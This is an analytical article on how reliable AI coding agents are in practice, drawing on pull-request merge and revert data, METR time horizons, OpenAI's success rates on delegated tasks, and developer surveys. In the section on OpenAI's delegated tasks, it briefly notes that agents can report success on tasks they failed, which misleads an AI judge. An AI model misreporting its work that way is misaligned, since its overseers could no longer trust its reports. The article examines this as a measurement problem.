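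| Author | Pull requests | Median lines changed | Merged | Merged work later reverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 21,799 | 63 | 83% | 6.1% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 96 | 65% | 11.4% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 495 | 59% | 10.5% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 61 | 54% | 14.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 76 | 43% | 12.5% |
| People | 4,027 | 52 | 76% | 11.5% |

A merge is evidence of quality only if somebody checked the code. Codex's pull requests had a higher acceptance rate than people's, and every other agent's had a lower one, but review records exist for only 5.4% of the Codex pull requests, compared with 51.2% of Copilot's. Agarwal and colleagues found that in mid-2025 more than half of merged pull requests from agents had received no human review. The acceptance rate includes merges by developers who run an agent on a personal project and don't read the result.

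Agents can rank differently depending on which pull requests are counted. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) counts only closed pull requests that someone other than the author had reviewed or commented on. Copilot's acceptance rate in that group was 68.0%, 25 points higher than in the table, and it moved ahead of Devin, at 61.6%. The sample was also restricted to certain software licences, so review may not account for all of the difference.

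Acceptance also varies with the kind of work. In *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026), maintainers accepted documentation more readily than new features or bug fixes. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) reports that projects rejected 46% of 3,225 attempted bug fixes by Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude. That rejection rate is much higher than benchmark scores from the same period would suggest, but some of the rejections had nothing to do with the code. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, cites a study of agents' rejected pull requests in which the leading causes included reviewers abandoning them and other people having already submitted the same change.

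A project's attitude to agents also influences whether it accepts their work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) looked at agents' attempts to make programs faster. Projects that had merged at most 40% of agents' earlier pull requests accepted 33% of these changes, while those that had merged over 90% accepted 84%. No measured property of the changes made as much difference. Some projects may refuse work from agents, and others may attract developers who use agents well.

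Comparing a developer's own work with and without an agent removes some of these differences. Farrag describes a study by Watanabe and colleagues that did this for Claude Code. Projects merged Claude Code's pull requests less often than those the same developers wrote themselves, and most of the rejections with a stated reason concerned the project's circumstances. But more than 80% of the Claude Code pull requests were eventually merged, and fewer than half needed further human revision. The agents in this research were from 2025, but the results suggest that a developer who chooses the task and checks the code can get most of an agent's work accepted.

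Farrag's own research, which includes data up to September 2026, tests Zechner's claim that agents miss more existing code in larger codebases. Reviewers who notice that an agent missed existing code would likely point to it, so Farrag searched 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests for names of things that already existed elsewhere in the project. He found such names in 6.5% of the comments, and the odds of a comment containing one rose by 35% with every tenfold increase in the number of code files.

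But the same pattern appeared in human pull requests, and Farrag found no robust difference between human and agent pull requests, so large codebases seem to be hard for both. His method misses many such comments and can't detect duplicated code that the reviewer also overlooked, so Zechner could still be right about what ends up in the codebase.

People who use agents don't choose tasks at random. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) compared 18,375 pull requests made with agents to 95,759 human ones in Java projects. Those made with agents changed more code, with a median of 93 lines compared with 52, and projects merged them after a median of 36 minutes, compared with almost ten hours. Half of the projects had three stars or fewer. A quick merge in such a project may mean that the code was excellent, the task was trivial, or the author approved it alone.

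### After the merge

If skeptics are right that reviewers let agents' faults through, the faults should appear later as reverted changes and bug fixes. Kraishan followed merged pull requests for 90 days. Projects reverted Codex's work about half as often as people's and Devin's about 1.3 times as often. The other three agents' revert rates were statistically indistinguishable from people's. Agents' code also needed no more follow-up changes per line than people's. Kraishan concludes that the debt that skeptics feared hadn't appeared, at least within 90 days.

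His measure of reverts is crude. It counts a revert when the description of a later change to the pull request's most-edited file mentions one, so it misses faulty code that someone rewrote without calling it a revert, and it may count reverts of unrelated work. People also tend to revert a change only if it causes serious trouble soon after the merge, so a duplicated function or a confusing design would rarely lead to a revert.

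In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) used a finer measure and more recent code. They tracked individual lines in 182 active projects from May 2025 to May 2026 and classified the purpose of each later change that altered or removed a line. Overall, developers replaced agents' lines about as often as human ones, but they replaced agents' lines to fix bugs at a 49% higher rate (confidence interval 5% to 112%). Within 180 days of merging, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's.

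The increase is large in relative terms but small in absolute terms, at slightly more than one additional line in a change of 100 lines. Whether that matters depends on the bug, since one wrong line can corrupt a database. Automatic scanners also flagged 14% more potential security weaknesses per line in code added by agents, and 51% more of the most severe kind, though scanners raise false alarms.

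Xia and Miller probably understate the difference between agents and people. Developers often use AI without recording it, so some of the "human" code must have come from agents. On the other hand, they controlled for the project and the type of file but couldn't control for the difficulty of each task. If developers gave agents the newest and least settled features, that code would have needed more fixes whoever wrote it.

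They also found some support for the idea that damage accumulates. When the share of agent-written code in a project was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that a change in the following month was a correction were about 8% higher. People did much of this work, including more than half of the bug fixes to agents' lines. Projects that merged more code without review had relatively more rework on agents' code, by about 6% for every 10 percentage points. That fits the skeptics' warning about unread code, but careless projects may differ from careful ones in many other ways.

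Studies of whole projects also find growing complexity. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) reports that after projects adopted agents, warnings from automatic code checkers rose by about 18% and cognitive complexity, a score for how hard code is to follow, rose by about 39%. Some of the projects already differed from the comparison group before they adopted agents, so the agents may not have caused all of these increases. Xia and Miller describe a similar study of 807 projects that adopted Cursor. Development sped up for a while, but the added complexity and warnings remained and eventually slowed the projects down.

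This is roughly the decline Zechner predicts, though far milder than in the ruined codebases he describes. It also applies mostly to agents from 2025 and early 2026. A newer agent might leave fewer faults or fix those that earlier agents left. Agents already make nearly half of the bug fixes to agent-written lines.

### A fairer comparison

A better trial would combine METR's blind review with the conditions that real contributors work under. Maintainers would supply issues too new to be in any model's training data, and the trial would randomly assign each one to a current agent or a human contributor. Both would have the project's usual automatic checks and could revise their work in response to the reviewer's comments until the maintainer accepted it or gave up. Reviewers might still guess the author from the style, so they should record their guesses.

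The trial would need to record the maintainer's time and the number of revision rounds as well as the final decisions. If agents reached the human acceptance rate after one round of comments, METR's gap would mostly reflect unpolished first drafts. If they needed five rounds, developers would be right that checking takes too much work, even though the finished code was good. Researchers would also need to follow the merged code for at least six months, because reviewers can only reject code for faults they notice.

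## How often agents finish long tasks in real work

Benchmarks and merged pull requests leave out much of what people ask agents to do, because benchmark tasks have to suit automatic scoring and discarded attempts are never merged. In 2026 OpenAI began publishing estimates of how often agents finish the tasks its researchers give them. These estimates are much lower than the agents' time horizons would suggest.

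### METR's November results

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that the time horizons of the best public models were doubling about every 3.6 months. METR (2026) had put the doubling time for 2019 to 2025 at around seven months. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models now have 50% horizons of up to 27 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, but 27 hours is closer to three and a half eight-hour days.

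The rate of growth is more certain than the horizons themselves. In January, METR had measured how long humans take on only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the rest. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has since added more long tasks.

The blog post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much errors in the human task times could affect METR's results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. METR also averages only the successful human attempts, and accounting for failed ones raised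 the horizons by 28% to 47%.

METR also tested work that needs judgment, and the models did worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score.

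One likely reason for the difference is reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for good results. It works best when a computer can check the result immediately, such as by running a test on code. A researcher who chooses a new direction may not learn for months whether it was the right one. Epoch AI likewise found faster recent progress mainly in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

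### What OpenAI's researchers delegated

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI uses an AI agent to classify its researchers' sessions with coding agents as successes or failures, and groups the tasks by how long it estimates a person would need. "Researcher" means anyone in the research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

OpenAI's November report, which has the same main title, used an updated method. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results. In October, agents finished 46% of tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours, without human intervention, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

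So in October, researchers who gave an agent a three-hour job still had to step in or go without a result slightly more than half the time. Developers who complain that agents usually need help with substantial tasks would have been right even at the company that makes Codex.

But a task can still be worthwhile if the agent needs help. In the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention, so the overall success rate was more than double the rate without help. If the same was true in March, when the unassisted rate was 13%, researchers and agents together finished more than a quarter of these tasks. This is only a rough estimate because the method changed between the reports.

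In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Human help also explains how OpenAI could announce this, because its definition of an intern allows for human direction.

Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models and serve them to users. OpenAI's staff say that agents are excellent at troubleshooting research infrastructure. Several teams held office hours to help researchers with their experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them.

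The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers OpenAI interviewed also criticised the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop", meaning careless machine-made work. Of the ideas they discussed, they credited people with those behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of the team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents.

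These researchers can value agents that highly even though the agents fail more than half of their longer tasks. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand, and giving it to an agent and checking the result takes 20 minutes. At a success rate of 46%, the agent saves an average of 83 minutes of work per task, or about an hour after subtracting the 20 minutes. This assumes the researcher spots every failure immediately and spends no time trying to repair it.

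OpenAI's measure may also miss some of those failures. An AI judge can count a failed task as a success because the agent reported success. OpenAI tried to reduce this risk by counting only tasks whose outcome it could establish, but excluding the rest adds uncertainty. If OpenAI excluded a fifth of all tasks for this reason, a reported 46% could correspond to a true rate anywhere from 37% to 57%.

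### Why success can stay flat while agents improve

People who get good results from an agent usually start giving it harder work, which can hide the agent's improvement. Suppose a team delegates 80 easy tasks and 20 hard ones in March. The agent finishes 60% of the easy tasks and 10% of the hard ones, or 48 + 2 = 50 of the 100.

By October the agent succeeds on 80% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, up 20 points on each since March. The team has noticed, and now delegates 40 easy tasks and 60 hard ones. The agent finishes 32 + 18 = 50 of them, the same overall success rate as in March. It would have finished 70 of the March tasks. A developer on this team might reasonably say that agents fail as often as ever.

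Success rates can also rise because people learn which tasks not to delegate. With OpenAI's rates of 79% for monitoring and 25% for serving code, a researcher who delegated equal numbers of each would see 52% of them succeed. If three quarters of the tasks were monitoring, about 66% would succeed with the same agent.

Both effects may have influenced OpenAI's figures, and the company cautions that changes in what researchers delegate could explain some of the increase since March. In September it reported a shift towards longer and higher-level tasks. Comparing tasks of similar length partly corrects for that shift, but a vague three-hour task can be much harder than a well-specified one. If researchers were also delegating harder tasks of the same length, the doubling from 23% to 46% understates the agents' progress. OpenAI could check this by giving its October agents a sample of the tasks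 from March.

### Human effort behind merged Codex changes

Another way to measure long work is to estimate how much human effort the finished code would have taken. Epoch AI did this for Codex's public codebase, using 7,524 pull requests merged between April 2025 and June 2026. Three AI models estimated how long each change would take an experienced engineer without AI, and Epoch AI used the middle estimate. It then added up the hours for each day on which any of 41 core contributors worked.

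In the last quarter of 2025, contributors produced changes worth at least 24 hours of unassisted work on only 1.0% of these working days. The share rose to 5.1% in the next quarter and 8.2% in the second quarter of 2026. The increase began just after the time when Karpathy and Willison thought agents had become much more useful. Nobody can do that much unassisted work in a day, so if the estimates are roughly right, AI must have done a lot of the work on those days. On three in four working days in the second quarter of 2026, though, contributors produced less than 12 hours' worth.

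Like Anthropic's 90%, these figures count only merged work, so they don't give a success rate. They also don't show how much attention that work needed from the engineers.

As with METR's estimates from its own staff's sessions, the hours are only an upper bound on the time AI saved. The AI judges agreed closely about which changes were larger, but on a typical change the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. That disagreement also matters for OpenAI's success rates, because one judge could easily estimate five hours for a task that another estimates at two.

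### Naam's 33-fold gap

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam argues that time horizons badly overstate what agents can do in real work. He uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines results from many benchmarks, to estimate a model's 80% time horizon, the length of task it should complete 80% of the time. He then compares this estimate with 80% horizons for work inside OpenAI and Google, taking Google's data from the company's model card for Gemini 4 Argon.

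Naam's figures imply in-house horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The benchmark estimates for the same models are 33 times OpenAI's in-house horizon and 41 times Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, he estimates a horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's in-house figure and 177 times Google's.

Twelve minutes seems impossibly short for agents that finish nearly half of all tasks lasting two to four hours. Both can be true, however, if success falls only slowly as tasks get longer. METR's formula gives a rough check, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of OpenAI's two groups. In October there were 1.17 failures for every success in the shorter group and 1.86 in the longer one. Doubling the length therefore multiplied the ratio of failures to successes by 1.58. In METR's formula this factor equals 2^β, so β is about 0.66, and

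h ≈ 2.2 hours

80% horizon ≈ 2.2 × 4^(−1/0.66) ≈ 0.27 hours, or 16 minutes.

This is close to Naam's figure. The same calculation for March shows how differently the two horizons have changed.

| OpenAI's delegated tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
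| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. That is slower than METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, so Naam seems to be right that the gap is widening, although a shift to harder tasks could have the same effect.

The 80% horizon hardly changed, even though the success rate doubled in one group of tasks and nearly tripled in the other. This is weak evidence about the agents, because the 80% horizon is extrapolated to tasks far shorter than those in either group. If agents had succeeded on 36% of the longer tasks instead of 35%, the estimated horizon would have been 13 minutes instead of 16, even though the agents would have done slightly better. Success rates on short tasks would give a more reliable estimate.

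Ratios between very short and very long horizons also exaggerate differences in ability. Fithian found that 30-minute benchmark tasks are not much harder for AI than 2-minute ones. If real work follows the same pattern, a small improvement could raise an in-house horizon from 9 minutes to 30.

### Three objections to the comparison

Naam notes the objection that the Capabilities Index may be the wrong measure. Comparing METR's horizon directly with the one implied by OpenAI's data avoids the index. The best public models have a 50% horizon of about 27 hours on METR's new tasks, compared with 2.2 hours for delegated work at OpenAI. This 12-fold gap is still large, but much smaller than the 33-fold one.

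If Anthropic is far ahead of OpenAI and Google, that could explain part of the ratios of 133 and 177, which use the best model from any company, but not the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare OpenAI's and Google's models with benchmark estimates for those same models. A 33-fold longer horizon would take five doublings, or a year and a half at METR's pace, and it seems unlikely that Anthropic's agents are that far ahead in ordinary work.

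Outsiders can't rule it out, though. Naam complains that Anthropic hasn't released data as detailed as OpenAI's, and Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's assessment. Anthropic's 26% figure for research and development led by Claude isn't a success rate.

The objection about impossible tasks is stronger. People who build a benchmark try to include only tasks that someone can do, but in real work a researcher may ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist or to make a wrong idea work. If 20% of the tasks are impossible, even a perfect agent can't score more than 80%, so its 80% horizon doesn't measure its ability.

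Even if only 15% of the tasks in each of OpenAI's groups were impossible, agents would have finished 54% of the possible tasks in the shorter group and 41% in the longer one. The implied 50% horizon would rise from 2.2 to 3.5 hours, and the 80% horizon would double to just over half an hour. Nobody has published the true share, and OpenAI may already have excluded some impossible tasks as uncertain.

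### How much of the gap is real

Success rates are easier to compare than horizons. If β is 1, an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours should finish about 91% of tasks that take a person 2.8 hours. OpenAI's researchers saw a success rate of 46%, which is 45 percentage points lower.

Some of the gap probably comes from METR and OpenAI estimating human time differently. METR's times are for skilled people new to a project, while OpenAI's may be closer to the time a researcher who knows the work would need. If newcomers take three times as long, METR's 27 hours equal nine hours for someone who knows the project, and the expected success rate falls from 91% to 76%. If 15% of the tasks are also impossible, the rate falls to 65%.

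These assumptions are fairly generous to the agents, and they account for 26 of the 45 points. The other 19 probably reflect a real difference between benchmark tasks and delegated work. Researchers may leave out instructions that a benchmark would include, and they can reject work that would pass a test. When METR's maintainers reviewed code that had passed its tests, agents' success rates fell by a similar 24 points, although the agents were older and the tasks smaller.

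On this estimate, somewhat more than half of the gap comes from definitions. The split could easily be different, because nobody has measured the share of impossible tasks or compared the two ways of estimating human time. OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty by running its classifier on METR's tasks to see whether it assigns the same lengths and outcomes as METR does.

Researchers deciding what to delegate can rely more on the 46% figure than on the 27-hour figure, because impossible requests waste their time just as agents' mistakes do. Anyone forecasting what agents will be able to do needs to separate impossible requests from mistakes, because a better model can correct its mistakes but can't find a bug that doesn't exist.

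## What surveys of developers measure

OpenAI's success rates cover only its own researchers. Surveys reach tens of thousands of developers around the world and supply many of the percentages people quote in arguments about coding agents. But most of the questions are about trust, liking or hours saved, and developers' answers to any of these can change even if agents fail just as often as before.

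Stack Overflow's yearly survey is one of the largest. In 2025, 33% of respondents trusted the accuracy of AI tools and 46% distrusted it, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026). A year later, Stack Overflow announced that more than 87% had some level of trust in AI's output, "a huge increase from 31% last year". The question had changed between the two surveys, which could account for the whole apparent shift in developers' opinions.

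### How 33% became 87%

In 2025 Stack Overflow asked respondents to rate their trust in the accuracy of AI tools on a scale from high trust to high distrust. In 2026 it asked how much they trusted "the output from AI tools or AI agents" in their workflow, and offered six statements instead of a scale.

| Answer in 2026 | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts it when the output is easy to verify | 6,872 | 48.0% |
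| Trusts it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 2,329 | 16.3% |
| Trusts it for low-risk tasks only | 2,326 | 16.3% |
| Trusts it for many tasks, including important decisions | 949 | 6.6% |
| Doesn't trust it for most tasks | 1,754 | 12.3% |
| Not sure, or doesn't use AI tools | 74 | 0.5% |

The 87% is the sum of the first four rows. None of those answers is a claim that AI is usually accurate. A developer who finds an agent wrong half the time could honestly report trusting it when the output is easy to verify, because checking catches the errors. In 2025 the same developer would probably have chosen "somewhat distrust".

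The whole rise in reported trust between the two surveys could have happened without anyone changing their mind. Of every 100 respondents in 2025, 33 trusted AI, 46 distrusted it and 21 gave some other answer. The total would rise from 33 to 87 in 2026 if the 21 and 33 of the 46 distrusters (about seven in ten) each found a conditional statement that suited them, such as "I trust it for low-risk work tasks only".

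The 2026 figure also depends heavily on what counts as trust. Only 23% of respondents trusted AI for many tasks, and only 7% would rely on it for important decisions. The statements they chose from overlap, since a developer who uses agents only for low-risk work that is easy to check fits two of them. Stack Overflow's commentary combines these two when it describes the 48% as trusting AI only for "low risk, easily verifiable tasks", although the statement those respondents chose doesn't mention risk.

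The people answering may have changed as well. In 2025 about a fifth of respondents didn't use AI tools, including those who planned to start, according to a chart in The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping*. In 2026 only 74 people out of 14,304 said they were unsure or didn't use AI. Either there were almost no non-users left, or most of them didn't answer this question. If the 2025 trust figure included non-users and none of them trusted AI, leaving them out would have raised the figure from 33% to about 42%.

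Much of the distrust in the 2025 survey must have been about chatbots and autocomplete rather than coding agents. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that only 31% of respondents used agents that year, and that the share had reached 59% in a smaller survey in April 2026.

Trust may well have risen in 2026, because the agents improved. Stack Overflow could have measured any rise by asking a random half of its respondents the old question.

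### Conflicting figures for 2025

Published versions of the 2025 trust figure differ. Rowe (2025), in *Survey*, gives 33%, down from 43% the year before. Stack Overflow's own announcement, *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), gives 29%, down from 40%.

Both pairs of figures probably come from the same answers, but the lower pair seems to leave out the people who trusted AI most. About 3% of respondents in 2025 said they highly trusted AI. Subtracting them from 33% leaves 30% who somewhat trusted it, and subtracting 3 points from the 43% for 2024 leaves 40%. The small remaining difference from the lower pair seems to come from rounding. Stack Overflow's chief executive gives figures of about 30% and about 40% in McKinsey's *Building trust to scale AI*, which also fit this explanation.

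The 31% in the 2026 announcement matches neither version. Shein (2025), in *Stack Overflow*, reported that 31% of developers distrusted AI in 2024, so the announcement may give the wrong number.

The 2025 answers also may not be comparable with those from 2024, because Stack Overflow notes that it introduced a neutral option in 2025, which shifted some responses. But trust and distrust in 2024 add up to only 74%, so about a quarter of respondents must have given some other answer that year. A neutral option should also draw people away from both trust and distrust, but distrust rose by 15 points. The fall in trust between 2024 and 2025 is much better supported than the rise in 2026.

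### Liking AI and trusting it

Stack Overflow has also asked for several years how favourably developers view AI tools. This comes closer to being a repeated question.

| Year | Favourable to AI tools | Unfavourable | Trusted their accuracy | Distrusted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 72.0% | 6.4% | 43% | 31% |
| 2025 | 59.7% | 20.4% | 33% | 46% |
| 2026 | 62.0% | 21.5% | different question | different question |

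Favourability had been above 70% in 2023 as well, according to The Decoder. It fell by 12 points in 2025, when the share with an unfavourable view more than tripled, and was nearly unchanged in 2026. Stack Overflow describes the 2026 result as increased favour, but the share with an unfavourable view also rose by about a point, and the share with neither view shrank.

The wording of this question also changed slightly. The milder positive answer was "favorable" in 2024 and 2025 and "somewhat favorable" in 2026. A lukewarm developer might accept the new label after rejecting the old one, and it wouldn't take many such developers to produce a two-point rise. If attitudes to AI had changed as much as the jump from 31% to 87% implies, favourability would probably have risen by more than two points.

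People can like AI tools without trusting them, and the reverse. In 2025, 37.4% of people learning to program trusted the accuracy of AI, slightly more than the 33% of all respondents. But only 52.8% of learners viewed AI favourably, compared with 59.7% of all respondents. A learner may think AI's answers are mostly right and still resent its effect on learning or on the chance of a first job. Stack Overflow found that the share of developers who didn't see AI as a threat to their jobs fell from 68% to 64% in the year that favourability dropped. None of these figures measures how often an agent's code is faulty.

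### Daily users trust AI more

Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* reports that 49% of daily users trusted AI in 2025, compared with 30% of weekly users. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 71% of daily users viewed AI at least somewhat favourably, compared with 62% of all respondents.

Higher trust among developers who use AI daily doesn't show that using it builds trust, or that distrustful developers just need more practice, because developers who already trust AI may be more likely to use it. If 40 of 100 developers trust AI, 30 of those 40 might use it every day because they expect good results. Of the 60 who don't trust it, 20 might use it every day because their employer insists. Then 60% of the daily users would trust AI, compared with 20% of the others, even though using it had changed no one's mind.

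Disappointed users add to the effect. Someone who uses an agent daily for a month, loses patience and stops will be among the occasional users in the next survey. Some developers also have work that suits agents better, such as small web applications with good tests, which would give them good reason both to use an agent every day and to trust it.

Between 2024 and 2025, the share of respondents using AI tools rose from 62% to 79% while trust fell. Using the tools could still create trust, because the newcomers may have been more suspicious than the people who started earlier. A fair test would be to survey the same developers before and after they start using an agent, or to give agents to a random selection of people, as Anthropic did with social scientists.

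The frequency figures also help show where the distrust in 2025 came from. About 47% of respondents used AI daily and 18% weekly. If those shares also held among the people who answered the trust question, daily and weekly users account for 28 of the 33 percentage points of trust, and trust among everyone else was only about 13%. Many in that group didn't use AI at all. Their distrust may be reasonable, but it isn't based on daily use of the tools.

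### Experienced developers trust it less

Experienced developers were the most distrustful group. The Decoder reports that 20% of them highly distrusted AI in 2025 and 3% highly trusted it.

Experienced developers also use AI less. In February 2026 Stack Overflow surveyed almost 900 of its users, with questions designed in partnership with OpenAI, and found that 56% of experienced developers used AI at work every day, compared with 59% of those in mid-career and 68% of those starting out. But this gap in use probably explains little of the difference in trust. In the 2025 figures, trust was about 30 points higher among daily users than among everyone else, so a 12-point difference in daily use would lower average trust by only about four points.

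Experienced developers may notice faults that beginners miss, in which case their distrust is good evidence of unreliability. They may also do harder work, on older systems where AI does worse. Or they may be quick enough by hand that a mediocre suggestion isn't worth reading, so their distrust reflects their own speed as much as the agent's quality. A survey can't separate these explanations, but an experiment could, by giving developers with different amounts of experience the same set of agent-written changes, some with known faults, and comparing how many faults each group finds.

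### Who takes the survey

Stack Overflow's survey respondents are volunteers whom the company finds mainly through its own website, blog and email list, according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026). Frequent users of the site are therefore more likely to take part. Developers who have never used the site, or who now ask an agent every question and no longer visit, are less likely to see the survey.

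Of the 30,903 people who responded in 2026, only 14,304, or 46%, answered the question about trust. The questionnaire had 103 questions, so many people may have given up or skipped this one. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of less than one percentage point. But these respondents volunteered, so the sample size makes the results look more precise than they are. Having more volunteers doesn't correct for any differences between them and other developers.

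The definition of a professional developer also changed. Until 2025 it meant anyone who described themselves as a developer by profession. Stack Overflow didn't ask this in 2026, so Our World in Data instead counts respondents who create code as a primary part of their job. That could include a scientist who writes analysis scripts all day and exclude a senior developer who mostly reviews other people's work. Reviewers do much of the work of dealing with faulty code, so excluding them could make agents look better. The question about AI use also changed in 2026, from tools used in the "development process" to those used in "your role at work".

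Stack Overflow has a commercial interest in whether developers trust AI. AI tools have taken many of its visitors, and it now sells companies technical knowledge meant to make AI more trustworthy. Its 2025 survey found that developers relied on several community sites and used Stack Overflow the most. The company wrote that this validated its vision of providing "trusted, human-verified knowledge". Stack Overflow chooses the survey's questions and writes the headlines about the results, though there is no sign that it altered any answers.

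### Atlassian's missing hours

In a 2025 survey by Atlassian, which makes software for planning and tracking work, 68% of developers said that AI saved them more than ten hours a week. A year later, only about a quarter said so. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) gives the figure as 26%, and Inside IT's *Zeitersparnis durch KI in der Softwareentwicklung sinkt* (2026) gives 25%.

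The tools didn't get worse that year, and 87% of the practitioners in the new survey said AI helped them write and ship code faster, so something else must have changed.

The 68% may have been far too high. Ten hours is a quarter of a 40-hour week. Atlassian's *The State of Developer Experience in 2025* (2025) also counted time saved on tasks other than coding, but probably few respondents timed any of it. METR's participants did record their times, and they were still wrong about whether AI had saved them time. Atlassian's earlier results were just as volatile. According to Atlassian's *Reimagining software development around an AI-native SDLC*, the share of developers who said AI saved them any time rose from 38% in 2024 to 99% in 2025. The real savings are unlikely to have risen and fallen so steeply.

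The sample also changed, from 3,500 developers and managers in Atlassian's *State of Developer Experience Report 2025* (2025) to just over 1,100 practitioners and about 400 leaders in the 2026 survey. Many respondents in 2025 could remember working without AI and may have compared it with that, whereas by 2026 some may have been comparing the new tools with the previous year's.

The explanation closest to the skeptics' complaint is that developers spent the saved time on other work. In 2026, 65% of respondents reported extra effort reviewing AI-generated code. Suppose a developer codes for 16 hours a week and AI halves that, saving eight hours. If colleagues also produce more code and reviewing it takes three extra hours, the net saving is five hours. The developer can then truthfully say that AI greatly speeds up coding and that it doesn't save ten hours a week.

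The coverage may overstate how many developers face more friction. Inside IT reports that 72% agreed there was more friction in software development than before AI, while InfoQ reports that 28% saw noticeably less. Because these figures add up to 100%, the 72% may be everyone who didn't report noticeably less friction, including people who saw no change.

Atlassian sells products for several of the problems it describes, including searching for information and unclear requirements. It has also bought DX, a company that measures developers' productivity and helps firms judge their spending on AI. A finding that writing code is fast but everything around it is slow suits this business. But Atlassian also sells a coding agent, Rovo Dev, and a collapse in reported time savings does nothing to promote it. This makes it less likely that the company produced the fall on purpose, though it doesn't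 make the reported hours any more accurate.

Sixty percent of the practitioners also said their company treats AI use as a sign of productivity. At companies that do, high usage partly reflects what managers reward.

### JetBrains and DORA

JetBrains, a company that makes code editors, published its latest yearly survey in November 2026. The survey had 28,945 respondents, and 96% of employed respondents used at least one AI tool at work, according to DoNews' *JetBrains发布2026开发者报告* (2026), an AI-written news brief. More than half of those who used agents had relied on AI for over 60% of their development tasks in the previous month, and 58% of developers said AI-generated code needed extra review.

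That last figure is close to Atlassian's 65%, although the companies recruited different people and have different products to sell. Such agreement is stronger evidence than one very large sample. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery*, describes another JetBrains report in which teams complained of pressure on reviewers and worried about reliability. Still, developers may spend more time on review because agents' code has more faults, or only because there is more code to read.

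JetBrains takes more care over its sample than most companies. For its *State of Developer Ecosystem Report 2025* (2025), it weighted the answers by respondents' country, employment, programming languages and use of JetBrains products, but still warned that its own customers might have been more likely to respond. Weighting can correct the results if too many respondents come from one country, but not if people with strong opinions about AI are more likely to respond.

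DORA, a Google research programme that studies how teams deliver software, has a better way to study reliability. Its questionnaire, *Survey Questions*, asks about AI use and about the software a team works on, and its researchers then look for connections between the answers. Respondents don't have to judge whether AI caused a problem, so their enthusiasm or resentment affects the result less.

According to the summary of the 2025 results in *AI doesn't fix your engineering org. It amplifies whatever's already there* (Sev, 2026), 90% of developers used AI at work and more than 80% felt more productive. Teams that used more AI delivered more software, but their releases failed or needed repair more often. Harvey (2026), in *AI is an Amplifier*, interprets this as AI amplifying whatever a team already does well or badly, and identifies code review as a bottleneck.

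DORA's data are still self-reported, and firms under pressure to release quickly may both adopt more AI and have more failures. The connection between AI adoption and failures is a reason to check teams' deployment records, which would show whether changes written with agents fail more often than the same team's other changes.

### What developers check and won't delegate

Questions about what developers do with AI are better evidence of reliability than questions about how they feel, because developers who turn down an agent's help have to do the work without it. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 67% of respondents who developed with AI used it to generate code in areas they knew well, and 61% used it for debugging. Only 20% used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems, the live systems that customers depend on.

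Many developers never work on production systems, and some employers don't let agents near them, so part of the difference has nothing to do with agents' mistakes. Mistakes in production also do more damage. If an agent saves an hour on a task and each failure loses two hours, it is worth using as long as it fails less than half the time. If each failure loses 50 hours, it has to fail on fewer than one task in 50. A developer could reasonably use the same agent for coding but not for production work. The 20% therefore suggests that many developers don't yet believe failures are rare enough for production, but it doesn't show that agents perform badly there.

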